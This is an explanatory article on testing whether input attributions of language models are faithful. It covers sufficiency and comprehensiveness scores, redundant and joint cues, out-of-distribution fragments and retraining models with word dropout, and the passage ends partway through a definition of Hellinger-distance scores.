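# Testing whether input attributions are faithful: sufficiency, necessity and distractor tokens

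## What is a faithful explanation of a language model's output?

An input attribution explains a single output of a language model by scoring each piece of text the model read for how much it contributed to that output. The attribution is faithful if the scores match what the model actually used. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Deng and colleagues, 2021) mentions some of those who want such explanations: a researcher debugging a model, a doctor who has to justify a decision that a diagnostic model suggested, and a company looking for biases that its model picked up from the training data. All of them will act on the explanation, so it matters whether it is faithful, but checking this is much harder than producing the attribution.

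### What a language model reads and predicts

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Large Language Models*, a draft chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the fragment "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. If the model picks "all", it adds the word to the text and predicts again from the longer version.

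The context is all the input the model has for one of these predictions. It includes the model's own earlier output, so it grows with every token. An answer of two hundred tokens comes from two hundred predictions, and each can have a different explanation.

Tokens are often whole words, but many are fragments. In an example from *Machine Translation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a Google system keeps "makers" and "seat" whole but splits "Jet" into "J" and "et", and "feud" into "fe" and "ud". An attribution gives each fragment its own score, which can look odd to a reader who expects one score per word.

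Translation adds a second text to the context. The textbook design for it is the encoder-decoder. The encoder turns each token of the source sentence into a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its surroundings. The decoder then generates the translation one token at a time, using the tokens it has already generated and, through a component called cross-attention, the encoder's numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) used this design when it introduced the transformer, now the most widely used kind of network for language.

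In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the source sentence is "The green witch arrived" and the Spanish translation is "Llegó la bruja verde". When the decoder predicts "bruja" (witch), its context is the full English sentence plus "Llegó la". The first Spanish word, "Llegó", translates the last English word, "arrived", so a bilingual reader would expect an explanation of "Llegó" to point to the end of the English sentence.

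*DLUT and GTCOM's Large Language Model Based Translation System for WMT25*, an entry in a yearly translation competition, describes a shift from specialised encoder-decoders to general-purpose language models. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used language models both to write candidate translations and to vote on the best one. Models like GPT, Claude and Llama have only a decoder, so the source sentence and the translation are in the same sequence. This changes little for attribution, because the context is still the source plus the translation so far. Vafa and colleagues ran their translation experiments on a small encoder-decoder with 40 million parameters.

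### From scores to a rationale

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give a simple example of an attribution. If a classifier labels "great food" as positive, an explanation method might score "great" above "food". Methods for computing such scores fall into a few families.

Gradient methods score each token by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the list of numbers representing that token in the model changed slightly. The gradient can be close to zero for a token that matters a great deal if the model's output has already levelled off. A popular variant, integrated gradients, addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

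Attention methods use the model's own attention weights as the attribution, sometimes averaged over layers. Each layer of a transformer already computes these weights, which set how much each position draws on the others, so the method needs almost no extra computation. But Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, caution that raw attention is not always faithful to the model's decisions. One reason is that a position deep in the network already holds a mixture of information from several tokens.

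Deletion methods remove a token or replace it with a blank, then run the model again. The more the output value drops, the higher the token's score. This is closest to what people mean by "the model used this word", but it takes many runs and gives the model broken sentences as input.

These methods can disagree about the same prediction. Poerner and colleagues trained networks to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. One input was "the link provided by the editor above", and the next verb was "encourages". The grammatical subject is "link", and an explanation method gets a full hit if it gives that word the highest score. One of the methods picked "editor". Both nouns are singular, so the network could have got the right answer from either, and we can't tell from the grammar which one it used.

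A list of scores is also hard to check because it has no cutoff between important and unimportant tokens. A rationale has one, because it is a specific subset of the context, offered as the explanation of one prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, required a rationale to be short and to be enough for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In their beer reviews, if a model predicts five stars for a beer's look, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" should be enough on its own to produce that rating. They trained two components together, one to choose the words and one to predict the rating from only those words.

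Someone who wants to explain an existing model usually has a ranking of tokens instead and must decide where to cut it. One option is to keep a fixed number from the top. Vafa and colleagues applied a stricter rule to their gradient and attention rankings, adding tokens in rank order until the model made its original prediction from those tokens alone. Under this rule, a single ranking mistake can make the rationale much longer. If the prediction depends on a token ranked thirtieth, the rationale also includes the twenty-nine tokens above it, whether or not they affected the prediction.

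An explanation also depends on which tokens it may include. For translation, Vafa and colleagues allow both source tokens and earlier tokens of the translation. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that when a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the French words before "noir" can receive much of the credit that a reader expects to go to "black".

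In an example from Vafa and colleagues, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is given "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the" and must predict "constitutionality". Their method, which searches directly for a small set of words sufficient for the prediction, returns four of the ten words: "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". It leaves out "on Tuesday", as one would hope, and "rejected". The second omission is less obvious, but a court can uphold a challenge to the constitutionality of something as well as reject it.

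The rationale includes "the" for a technical reason. A transformer predicts the next token from its representation of the last one, so Vafa and colleagues put the last token, here "the", into every rationale before the search begins. Its inclusion is therefore no evidence that the word carried any information about constitutional law.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can satisfy people without being true of the model, so a satisfying answer like the four words calls for some care. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. They found that many papers mixed the two or didn't specify which one they were measuring.

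An explanation that looks wrong to a person may still correctly identify what a model relied on. Poerner and colleagues trained classifiers to sort posts from online newsgroups by topic. In one post from the electronics group, Joel Kolstad asks whether radio frequencies can measure distance. A human annotator marked the words that seemed relevant to the topic, but not the name. An explanation method marked "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics. By the annotator's standard this is an error, since a surname has nothing to do with circuits. But 11 of the name's 13 occurrences in the whole collection are in electronics posts, which makes it an excellent clue for a program that learns from such counts.

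So the implausible explanation may well be the faithful one. Poerner and colleagues write only that classifiers "probably" learn the name as an indicator. The counts show that the clue was available and useful, but not that this classifier relied on it for this post. The natural way to test that would be to delete the name and see what happens to the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the opposite failure with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Here a plausible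 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because it removes the judge's reason to doubt.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject outright the idea of having people label which explanations are faithful and scoring methods against those labels. Nobody can supply the labels, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Human labels also fail on the model's mistakes, which are often the cases people most want to understand. Suppose a translation model renders "bass" in a sentence about a rock band as "lubina", the Spanish word for the fish. An annotator would mark the words that call for "bajo", the instrument, so agreement with that annotator can't explain why the model produced "lubina".

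Agreement with people is still worth measuring for some purposes, and Vafa and colleagues measure it separately from faithfulness. The problem persists in newer models. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that size and complexity have made it worse.

### Why the tests are indirect

When a model's weights are public, a researcher can save every number it computes on the way to a token, but these numbers are not ranked by importance. The version of GPT-2 that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned has 774 million parameters, and its prediction depends mathematically on every word in the context, including "Tuesday". To conclude that "Supreme" mattered and "Tuesday" didn't, someone has to apply an explanation method. That method may be wrong, and there is no independent record to check its answer against.

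Researchers can treat an attribution as a claim with testable consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map, a coloured display of token scores, as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and suggest designing stress tests for that claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a definition, under which an attribution is faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of specified interventions on the input. Anyone who calls an attribution faithful in this sense must name the interventions, and an attribution could do well on one set of them and badly on another. This fits with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. They think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and would rather know how far a given method can be relied on, for which models and which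 inputs.

The most direct intervention is to keep only the marked tokens. If GPT-2 is given only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", and "constitutionality" is still its most probable next token, the rationale is sufficient. The reverse test removes the marked tokens, which leaves "The on Tuesday rejected a to". If the four words were necessary, the model should now predict something else, or at least give "constitutionality" a much lower probability. Many papers call this measure comprehensiveness, including *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the name for a test of whether the marked tokens are necessary to the model's decision. Both tests give the model text quite unlike the sentences it was trained on, so it's unclear how much its behaviour there reveals about the original prediction.

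Adding text avoids some of this, because the original sentence stays whole. For example, we can put a sentence about somebody's holiday in front of the one about the Supreme Court. If the model still predicts "constitutionality", the explanation should still point to the court and the challenge, and any words it marks in the holiday sentence need explaining. Poerner and colleagues built a test on this principle by joining fragments of unrelated documents, and Vafa and colleagues did so by joining unrelated pairs of source sentences and translations. Vafa and colleagues particularly needed such a test because they had extended every method's rationales until the model repeated its prediction. All the rationales were therefore sufficient by construction, so a sufficiency test could not have distinguished good methods from bad ones.

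## How do tests of sufficiency and necessity work?

In both tests, a researcher runs the model on the full input and on an altered one, then measures how the original prediction changed. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the most common measures of token importance. The usual definitions come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people marked the words that support each answer.

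### The ERASER scores

Each score is the probability that the model gives its prediction on the full input, minus the probability it gives on the altered one:

sufficiency = p(prediction | full input) − p(prediction | rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(prediction | full input) − p(prediction | input without the rationale)

Both scores track the probability of the token the model predicted from the full input, even if it would prefer another token after words are removed. Suppose GPT-2 gives "constitutionality" a probability of 0.60 after the full sentence about the Supreme Court, 0.50 after only the four words of the rationale, and 0.05 after only the other six. The sufficiency score is then 0.10 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.55. Both are good results, because the low sufficiency score means that the rationale preserved the prediction, and the high comprehensiveness score means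 that removing the rationale made the prediction much less likely. Either score can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in the prediction without the rationale, which would be strange if the rationale was the reason for it.

The name "comprehensiveness" goes back to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which requires that the words outside the rationale not be enough to predict the answer. A rationale that meets this condition contains all the useful evidence. The paper also requires rationales to be compact, since otherwise the whole input would qualify. The whole input would also do very well on the ERASER scores, because keeping every word leaves the model's prediction unchanged and removing every word leaves the model without evidence.

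Comparisons between methods therefore have to control for the number of tokens selected. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-ranked tokens as people marked on average in that dataset, or compute the scores at several sizes and average them. They use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, which in a review of 200 tokens means the top 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100. Averaging avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it can hide differences in how well methods rank tokens. If removing the top tokens lowers the predicted probability by 0.5 at all five sizes, the method ranked the decisive tokens first. If the probability instead falls by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the method put weaker evidence at the top.

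A score depends on the model and the text as well as the explanation, so it's hard to say whether a given score is high. DeYoung and colleagues therefore included a baseline that ranks tokens at random, and compared it with attention, gradients and LIME. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model's coefficients as the token scores. On movie reviews, the random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, while LIME had 0.187 and 0.093. LIME did well across the benchmark, perhaps partly because it learns its scores from altered inputs, which the test also uses.

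Attention had mixed results on e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the random baseline on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but lost to it on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 against 0.487). Reporting only one score could therefore have made attention look better or worse than chance, depending on the score. Even reporting both doesn't guarantee a reliable result, since *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to artificially improve them.

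Researchers also disagree on whether a high or low sufficiency score is better. In ERASER lower is better, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* keeps that convention. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses it, and Huang and Chan also treat higher scores as better. A fall of 0.10 becomes 0.90 on a scale that subtracts the fall from one, so a reader who misses the change will rank the methods backwards. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* also found that rationales marked by people do not necessarily score well on either measure. This is awkward for a benchmark that judges plausibility by human rationales and faithfulness by these two scores.

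### Falling probability and changed predictions

The ERASER scores measure how far a probability falls. Vafa and colleagues instead require the model to keep ranking the same token first, whatever its probability.

The strict test and the graded score can disagree. After "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin's model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If it gave "all" 0.37 and "the" 0.39 from "thanks for" alone, the probability of "all" would have fallen by only 0.07, which is a good graded score. But the model would now predict "the", so the rationale would fail the strict test. Conversely, a token's probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.30 and still be the highest, if the rest is spread over thousands of alternatives. The rationale would then pass the strict test but get a poor graded score.

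That second case can't arise with a classifier that chooses between two labels, because the winning label always has at least half the probability. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, so the choice of test matters more. The strict test is better for finding out why the model wrote this word and not another, while the graded test is better for finding out where its confidence came from.

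Vafa and colleagues had another reason to require that the rationale alone preserve the model's prediction. Many methods for classifiers choose the rationale that minimizes the sum of a penalty for each word and a penalty for lost probability. When the penalty per word is large enough, the rationale with the lowest total contains no words, and Vafa and colleagues note that such methods do sometimes return empty rationales. Requiring the prediction to stay the same mostly prevents this, because an empty rationale could pass only if the model would have made the same prediction with no input words.

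### Redundant cues and joint cues

An explanation can pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity, or the reverse, even when nothing is wrong with it. In the first of two invented examples, a model reads "In Paris, the capital of France, most people speak" and predicts "French" with a probability of 0.90. Either place name is enough for this prediction. To keep the arithmetic simple, we vary only the two names and leave the other words in place. The probability is 0.87 with only "Paris", 0.88 with only "France", and 0.05 with neither.

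In the second example, the model reads "Seven minus four equals" and predicts "three", again with probability 0.90. This time it needs both numbers. The probability of "three" is 0.10 with "seven" alone, 0.12 with "four" alone, and 0.08 with neither.

| Rationale | Fall when the model has only the rationale (sufficiency) | Fall when the model loses the rationale (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
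| "Paris" | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "Paris", "France" | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| "seven" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| "seven", "four" | 0.00 | 0.82 |

"Paris" and "France" are each sufficient but not necessary, while "seven" and "four" are each necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who only removed words one at a time would therefore conclude that neither place name mattered, and one who only tested each word alone would dismiss both numbers.

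Each pair passes both tests, but requiring every rationale to do so conflicts with keeping rationales short. The smallest sufficient rationale for "French" contains just one of the place names. It correctly shows what is enough for the prediction, which may be what someone debugging the model wants, but the omitted name may still have influenced the prediction. To find everything the model could use to make the prediction, we need the removal test, which gives a longer rationale.

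Scores for single tokens have particular trouble with joint cues, which depend on several tokens together. In a fact-checking example from Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. The match between the two supports the verdict, but a list of separate scores cannot represent that match.

Many predictions mix the two patterns. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) describes a toy model that adds 0.4 for one feature and 0.1 for each of two others, and answers yes if the total is at least 0.5. With all three features the total is 0.6. Removing the large feature leaves 0.2, so it is necessary, but it isn't sufficient because it adds only 0.4 on its own. A small feature isn't sufficient either, and it isn't necessary because removing it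 leaves 0.5. Removing both small features leaves 0.4, which changes the answer to no.

### LIME and SHAP under both tests

Mothilal and Tan then tested the features ranked highest by two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, on real data. SHAP scores a feature by the average difference it makes when added to different combinations of the others. The models used tables of attributes such as education to predict people's incomes or whether they would repay a loan.

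Mothilal and Tan changed feature values rather than deleting them, because deleting a value from a table makes little sense. To test whether a feature was necessary, they let a search program change only that feature and counted how often the program could reverse the prediction. To test whether the feature was sufficient, they held it fixed and let the program change everything else. If the program could still reverse the prediction, the feature was not sufficient.

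The top features did poorly. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, none of the top three reached 50 per cent on necessity and many were below 30, while changing the features outside the top three reversed the prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was near zero on this dataset and on the income data. The most favourable dataset for LIME and SHAP was a set of loans that the lender had already graded. LIME ranked the grade first for 98 per cent of test cases and SHAP for 73 per cent, but with the main search program the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20 per cent.

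These figures are not as bad for LIME and SHAP as they look. The necessity comparison compares one feature with seventeen, and seventeen features offer many more ways to change a prediction. The sufficiency test is also much harsher than ERASER's, because the search program looks for values of the other features that will overturn the prediction, whereas ERASER only removes the other words. In the toy model above, no single feature could pass the sufficiency test. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, so the rankings were informative, but ranking first didn't guarantee that a feature was sufficient or necessary.

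Even the ordering had exceptions. On hospital data with over 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed more predictions than changing its first. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) reports similar mismatches for LIME and SHAP in models that assess oil and gas prospects. The percentages shouldn't be applied to language models, because none of these tests used text, where neighbouring words depend on each other much more than the columns of a table usually do.

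### Deletion tests for translation

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, ran a removal test on whole sentences. They added up each source word's scores over the entire translation, disabled the top-ranked words, and measured the loss in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. They disabled words by deleting them, replacing the numbers that represent them with zeros, or swapping in other words of the same grammatical type. Deletion did the most damage and swapping the least, but the best attribution methods ranked in the same order each time.

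Integrated gradients performed best. Disabling the five words it ranked highest lowered the BLEU score by over 4 points more than disabling five random words, and by around one point more than disabling the five words ranked highest by attention. In a transformer translating from Chinese to English, zeroing the top five words from integrated gradients cut the BLEU score by 55 per cent.

He et al. also ranked words by zeroing each one separately and recording the loss. This ranking beat integrated gradients when the test zeroed a single word, as expected, because the ranking and the test are then the same measurement. It did worse than integrated gradients when the test zeroed two or more words. Redundant cues would produce this pattern, because words like "Paris" and "France" both look unimportant if we remove them one at a time.

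BLEU is a doubtful measure for this purpose, though. It compares the output with a human translation, so it tracks whether the model still translates well, not whether it still makes its original prediction. If a source word led the model into a mistake, removing that word could raise the score, and a correct explanation of the mistake would look wrong.

A later test avoids this by checking individual output tokens. *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) used older recurrent networks with a single set of attention weights. For each token of the translation, the researchers set the largest weight to zero and recorded whether the network produced a different token. This is a strict test of whether the attention weight is necessary, but it leaves every source word in the input.

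From Czech to English, the token changed for 83 per cent of content words (such as nouns and verbs) and 46 per cent of function words (such as "the" and "of"). In one example, the network produced "century" while attending to the Czech word "sto", and still produced "century" with no attention on "sto". Moradi and colleagues also tested two other alterations, making all the weights equal and shuffling them, and only 33 per cent of function words changed under all three. The same researchers had found a similar pattern from German to English in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), where networks with altered attention still produced 68 per cent of the function words and 21 per cent of the content words.

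Their explanation is that the decoder gets most function words from the translation it has already produced. That is plausible, since English grammar often determines where "of" or "the" has to go. But a failed test doesn't prove that the network didn't use the source word. The encoder mixes information between positions, so some information from "sto" may reach the decoder through neighbouring positions.

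Moradi and colleagues then retrained the networks with a penalty for keeping a prediction when the attention was altered. The share of function words that changed under all three alterations rose from 33 to 82 per cent, with no loss of translation quality. The explanation method was the same, but it fitted the retrained networks better because they depended more on their attention. A score of this kind therefore always describes a method and a model together.

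The ranking of attribution methods also depends on the test. Nourbakhsh and colleagues fed attributions from large translation models into a smaller student model and measured how much its translations improved. Attention was among the most helpful methods and integrated gradients among the less helpful, roughly the opposite of what He and colleagues found. The results are compatible because helping a student model is a different test from damaging the original one. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that students gained most from attributions that a transformer can easily learn to reproduce, and these aren't necessarily the most faithful.

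### The tests on current language models

Researchers now use the same pair of measures on much larger models. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) propose an attribution method that traces the predicted token back through the network to the input in a single backward pass. They evaluate it with two measures modelled on ERASER's. They measure disruption by replacing the top-ranked tokens with zeros, and recovery by replacing all the other tokens instead.

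Disruption and recovery both measure the probability that remains, whereas ERASER measures how far it falls. Low disruption and high recovery are therefore good, the reverse of the directions in ERASER. Each score summarises results over a range of rationale sizes. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb film reviews and Known 1000, a set of factual sentences to complete.

| Ranking method | Known 1000, disruption (low is good) | Known 1000, recovery (high is good) | IMDb, disruption | IMDb, recovery |
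|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.22 | 22.78 | 84.44 | 85.93 |
| Attention in the last layer | 5.26 | 24.83 | 79.68 | 91.57 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 5.79 | 33.88 | 69.34 | 99.51 |

On the factual sentences, attention in the last layer was slightly better than the new method at finding tokens the model needed, but it was barely better than chance at finding a set of tokens that was sufficient. The new method was good at both. Jantsch and colleagues also subtract disruption from recovery to get a single total. Their method scores well above attention on this total (28.09 against 19.57), but the total doesn't show that attention did slightly better on the necessity test.

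Other recent results are similarly split. On Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan found that their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness, while no method dominated on sufficiency. They had every method keep the same expected number of words, because otherwise a method that assigns higher scores could gain an advantage by keeping more of the text. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models by removing tokens in two datasets, one of them for translation. Two variants of their method beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

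The film reviews show how much the scores depend on the text. When Jantsch and colleagues zeroed the tokens that the best method ranked highest, the disruption score was still 69, whereas removing random tokens from the factual sentences lowered it to 14. Reviewers usually express their opinion many times, so few of their words are necessary, like the two place names in the sentence about French. For the same reason, random tokens preserved the prediction almost as well as the best method's choices. A weak necessity score on such a text may accurately describe how the model reads it. The zeroing may also affect the score, since the model wasn't trained on reviews with many tokens zeroed.

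## Can a model's prediction be trusted when most of the input is missing?

Suppose a researcher gives GPT-2 only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", and it no longer predicts "constitutionality". The rationale may have left out a word that GPT-2 needed. But GPT-2 learned from whole texts, so it may also behave oddly when six words out of ten are missing. Such an input is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the model's training data. The test result is the same in both cases, so a failure may be due to the unusual input rather than a flaw in the rationale.

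Vafa and colleagues show that GPT-2 can predict badly when its only input is a single word. A transformer receives each token together with its position, so a researcher can put "the" in tenth place and leave the first nine places empty. GPT-2 predicts reasonable next words when "the" comes first in a text, but when "the" is the only token and is anywhere else, its top prediction is another "the". During training, GPT-2 saw "the" in tenth place many times, but always after nine other tokens, so it was never trained to predict what follows "the" after a gap.

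In the Supreme Court example, the search for a rationale begins with only the tenth word, "the", which comes right before "constitutionality". With an unmodified GPT-2, the search would start from a prediction that makes no sense.

Removal tests have the same problem, but there it can make the explanation look better than it is. "Constitutionality" may be unlikely after "The on Tuesday rejected a to" because the text is garbled, and removing four other words might have lowered its probability as much. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, found a similar problem when they tried to score explanations of generated text by the probability of a single token. That probability often fell almost to zero whether they kept the marked words or removed them. On the ERASER scores, any explanation would then look both insufficient and necessary.

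### Fragments that keep the prediction

A fragment can also preserve a model's prediction when it shouldn't. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues used input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word that gradients rank as least important, as long as the prediction stays the same. As Vafa and colleagues note, the remaining words were nonsensical and didn't match what other attribution methods marked, even though one would expect the most important words to remain.

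In the best-known example, a model reads a passage about Nikola Tesla and answers the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The word "did" is therefore an excellent rationale by the definition of sufficiency. It could even be a faithful one, if the model mostly ignores the question and picks the most likely answer from the passage. But the high confidence could also be an accident that arises because the model had never seen this one-word question in training.

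Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. Their image classifiers stayed confident when 95 per cent of an image was hidden and people could recognise nothing in the rest. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a category in a pattern that means nothing to a person. The remaining pixels still carried statistical information about the category, since new classifiers trained on only those pixels also reached high accuracy on the benchmark.

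A strange fragment may therefore be a real clue rather than a sign of a malfunction, as with the surname "Kolstad", which was associated with posts about electronics. Checking whether the fragment predicts the answer across many examples helps distinguish the two cases, and the experiments with second models described below do roughly that.

### Compatible predictions

To judge GPT-2's predictions on fragments, we need a standard to compare them with. Vafa and colleagues use the model's own predictions from full contexts. Suppose the first word of a text is "Heavy", the second is missing, and we want the probability that the third is "fell". The model assigns a probability to each word that could fill the gap, and a probability to "fell" after each of those words. In this invented example, only three words can fill the gap.

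| Missing word | Probability after "Heavy" | Probability that "fell" comes next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rain" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| "snow" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| "boxes" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.31. In general, if f stands for the model's ordinary predictions, the sum runs over every token k that could fill the gap:

p(third | first) = Σₖ f(third | first, k) × f(k | first)

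A model is compatible if it gives "fell" a probability of about 0.31 when it receives only "Heavy" and a gap. If it gives 0.02, that prediction is inconsistent with its predictions from complete texts, and a sufficiency test on this fragment would give a misleading result. When the fragment also contains a word after the gap, the sum must give more weight to the candidates that make that word likely.

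This sum takes too many model runs to compute for real rationales. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one gap requires about 50,000 runs and two gaps require about 2.5 billion. Vafa and colleagues instead train the model until a single run on the fragment gives roughly the right answer. They hide random words during training, which they call word dropout, and the model learns to predict the next token from the remaining words. If "Heavy" followed by a gap appears often in training, the model learns how frequently "fell" comes next when the missing word could be anything.

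Word dropout teaches the model about real text, whereas compatibility concerns the model's own predictions. The two coincide if the model has learned the language well. But if the model makes a systematic error only in full contexts, its predictions from fragments may not show that error, and people often want explanations of predictions that do.

The training also needs to include inputs with fewer than ten visible tokens, because rationales are often that short. Making every subset of the context equally likely would almost never produce such inputs, since it amounts to tossing a coin for each token. With GPT-2's maximum context of 1,024 tokens, the coin tosses would keep between 464 and 560 tokens 99 per cent of the time, and the probability of keeping fewer than ten is below 10⁻²⁸⁴.

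Vafa and colleagues therefore train GPT-2 on the full context half of the time. Otherwise they pick a random size, from one token to the full length, and keep a random subset of that size. About one draw in a hundred then keeps ten tokens or fewer. For their translation model, they make the fragments smaller still. In a source sentence of 20 tokens, each token has a 1 in 20 chance of staying, so on average one token remains. The hidden tokens differ between the model's four attention heads, which read the text in parallel. In a test, all four heads receive the same fragment, so the training resembles the test only roughly.

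### A language with a known answer

For English, we can't check whether a prediction from a fragment is right, because we don't know the true probabilities. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by using an artificial language. Each text consists of 17 random zeros and ones, an equals sign, and then whichever digit occurred more often, so we can calculate the correct prediction for any fragment. If the only visible digit is a one, the probability that the final digit is a one is about 0.60. With three visible ones and nothing else, the probability is 0.79, and with nine it is 1.

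They trained two small transformers on this language, one in the usual way and one with word dropout. Both reached a perplexity of 1.8 on complete texts. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.) On fragments, only the transformer trained with word dropout came close to the correct probabilities. The other's predictions didn't reflect the uncertainty that comes from seeing only a few digits.

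Good results on whole texts are therefore no evidence that a model handles fragments properly. We can't infer from this experiment how large the problem is in English, because neighbouring English words provide a lot of information about a missing one, whereas the digits in the artificial language are independent of each other.

The extra training seems to have done little harm to the larger models' performance. GPT-2's perplexity on held-out web text improved from 18.3 to 17.1. Vafa and colleagues don't credit word dropout for this, because the test text resembled the new training text more than it resembled GPT-2's original training data. A fairer comparison would be with a GPT-2 trained on the same new text with no words hidden. Without that comparison, the gain from more suitable text could be masking a small loss from word dropout. The translation model scored 34.8 BLEU both before and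 after. Training GPT-2 took 15 hours on one graphics processor, but the computation needed rises steeply for models a hundred times larger.

### Is it still the same model?

Zhao and Shan object that an explanation of the retrained model might not reflect how the original model reached its prediction. For example, the original GPT-2 and the compatible GPT-2 both produce "constitutionality", but they are different models and may compute it differently.

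The equal BLEU scores show that the two translation models are equally good, but not that they choose the same words or choose them for the same reasons. In experiments by Moradi and colleagues, retraining made translation networks depend far more on their attention weights with no loss of quality. Word dropout could plausibly change what a model relies on too. For example, if a model gets most of its evidence for "French" from "France", hiding "France" in half of the training texts should teach it to make better use of "Paris".

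This matters less for a company that trains its own model, because it can include word dropout from the start and release that version, so the model it explains is the one people use. An auditor who has to explain an existing model can't do this, and often has no access to the weights. For the auditor, Zhao and Shan's objection seems right to me on the evidence so far, though the retrained model may still be a useful approximation if the two models agree token by token on full contexts.

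Two other projects train models on inputs with missing words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that if a model hasn't been trained on such inputs, its scores on them partly reflect its starting assumptions and not what it learned from the data. They train text classifiers this way and then search for the sets of words that score best on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Only one of their search methods consistently beat random search. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar hide words while training a classifier for its task, then check statistically that inputs with hidden words are no longer unusual for it. Zhao and Shan's objection no longer applies here if people use the resulting classifier itself. But these methods suit models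 that fill in blanks, which already have a special token for a hidden word, unlike GPT-2 and its successors.

### Removing part of the information

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and make the deletions gentler. An ordinary test keeps or removes each token according to a cutoff, whereas a soft test uses the attribution scores as probabilities. Zhao and Shan keep about 80 per cent of the numbers that represent a token with a score of 0.8 and set the rest to zero. Huang and Chan keep or zero the whole token, with an 80 per cent chance of keeping it, and average the results over 15 random draws. To test necessity, both methods reverse the probabilities, so a score of 0.8 gives a 20 per cent chance of being kept.

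Both compare the model's predictions over its entire vocabulary before and after the change, because the probability of a single token was too sensitive. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

H = √( ½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Let D₀ be the distance between the original predictions and those from an input of zeros. If D is the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and D′ the distance when they tend to go, the two scores are:

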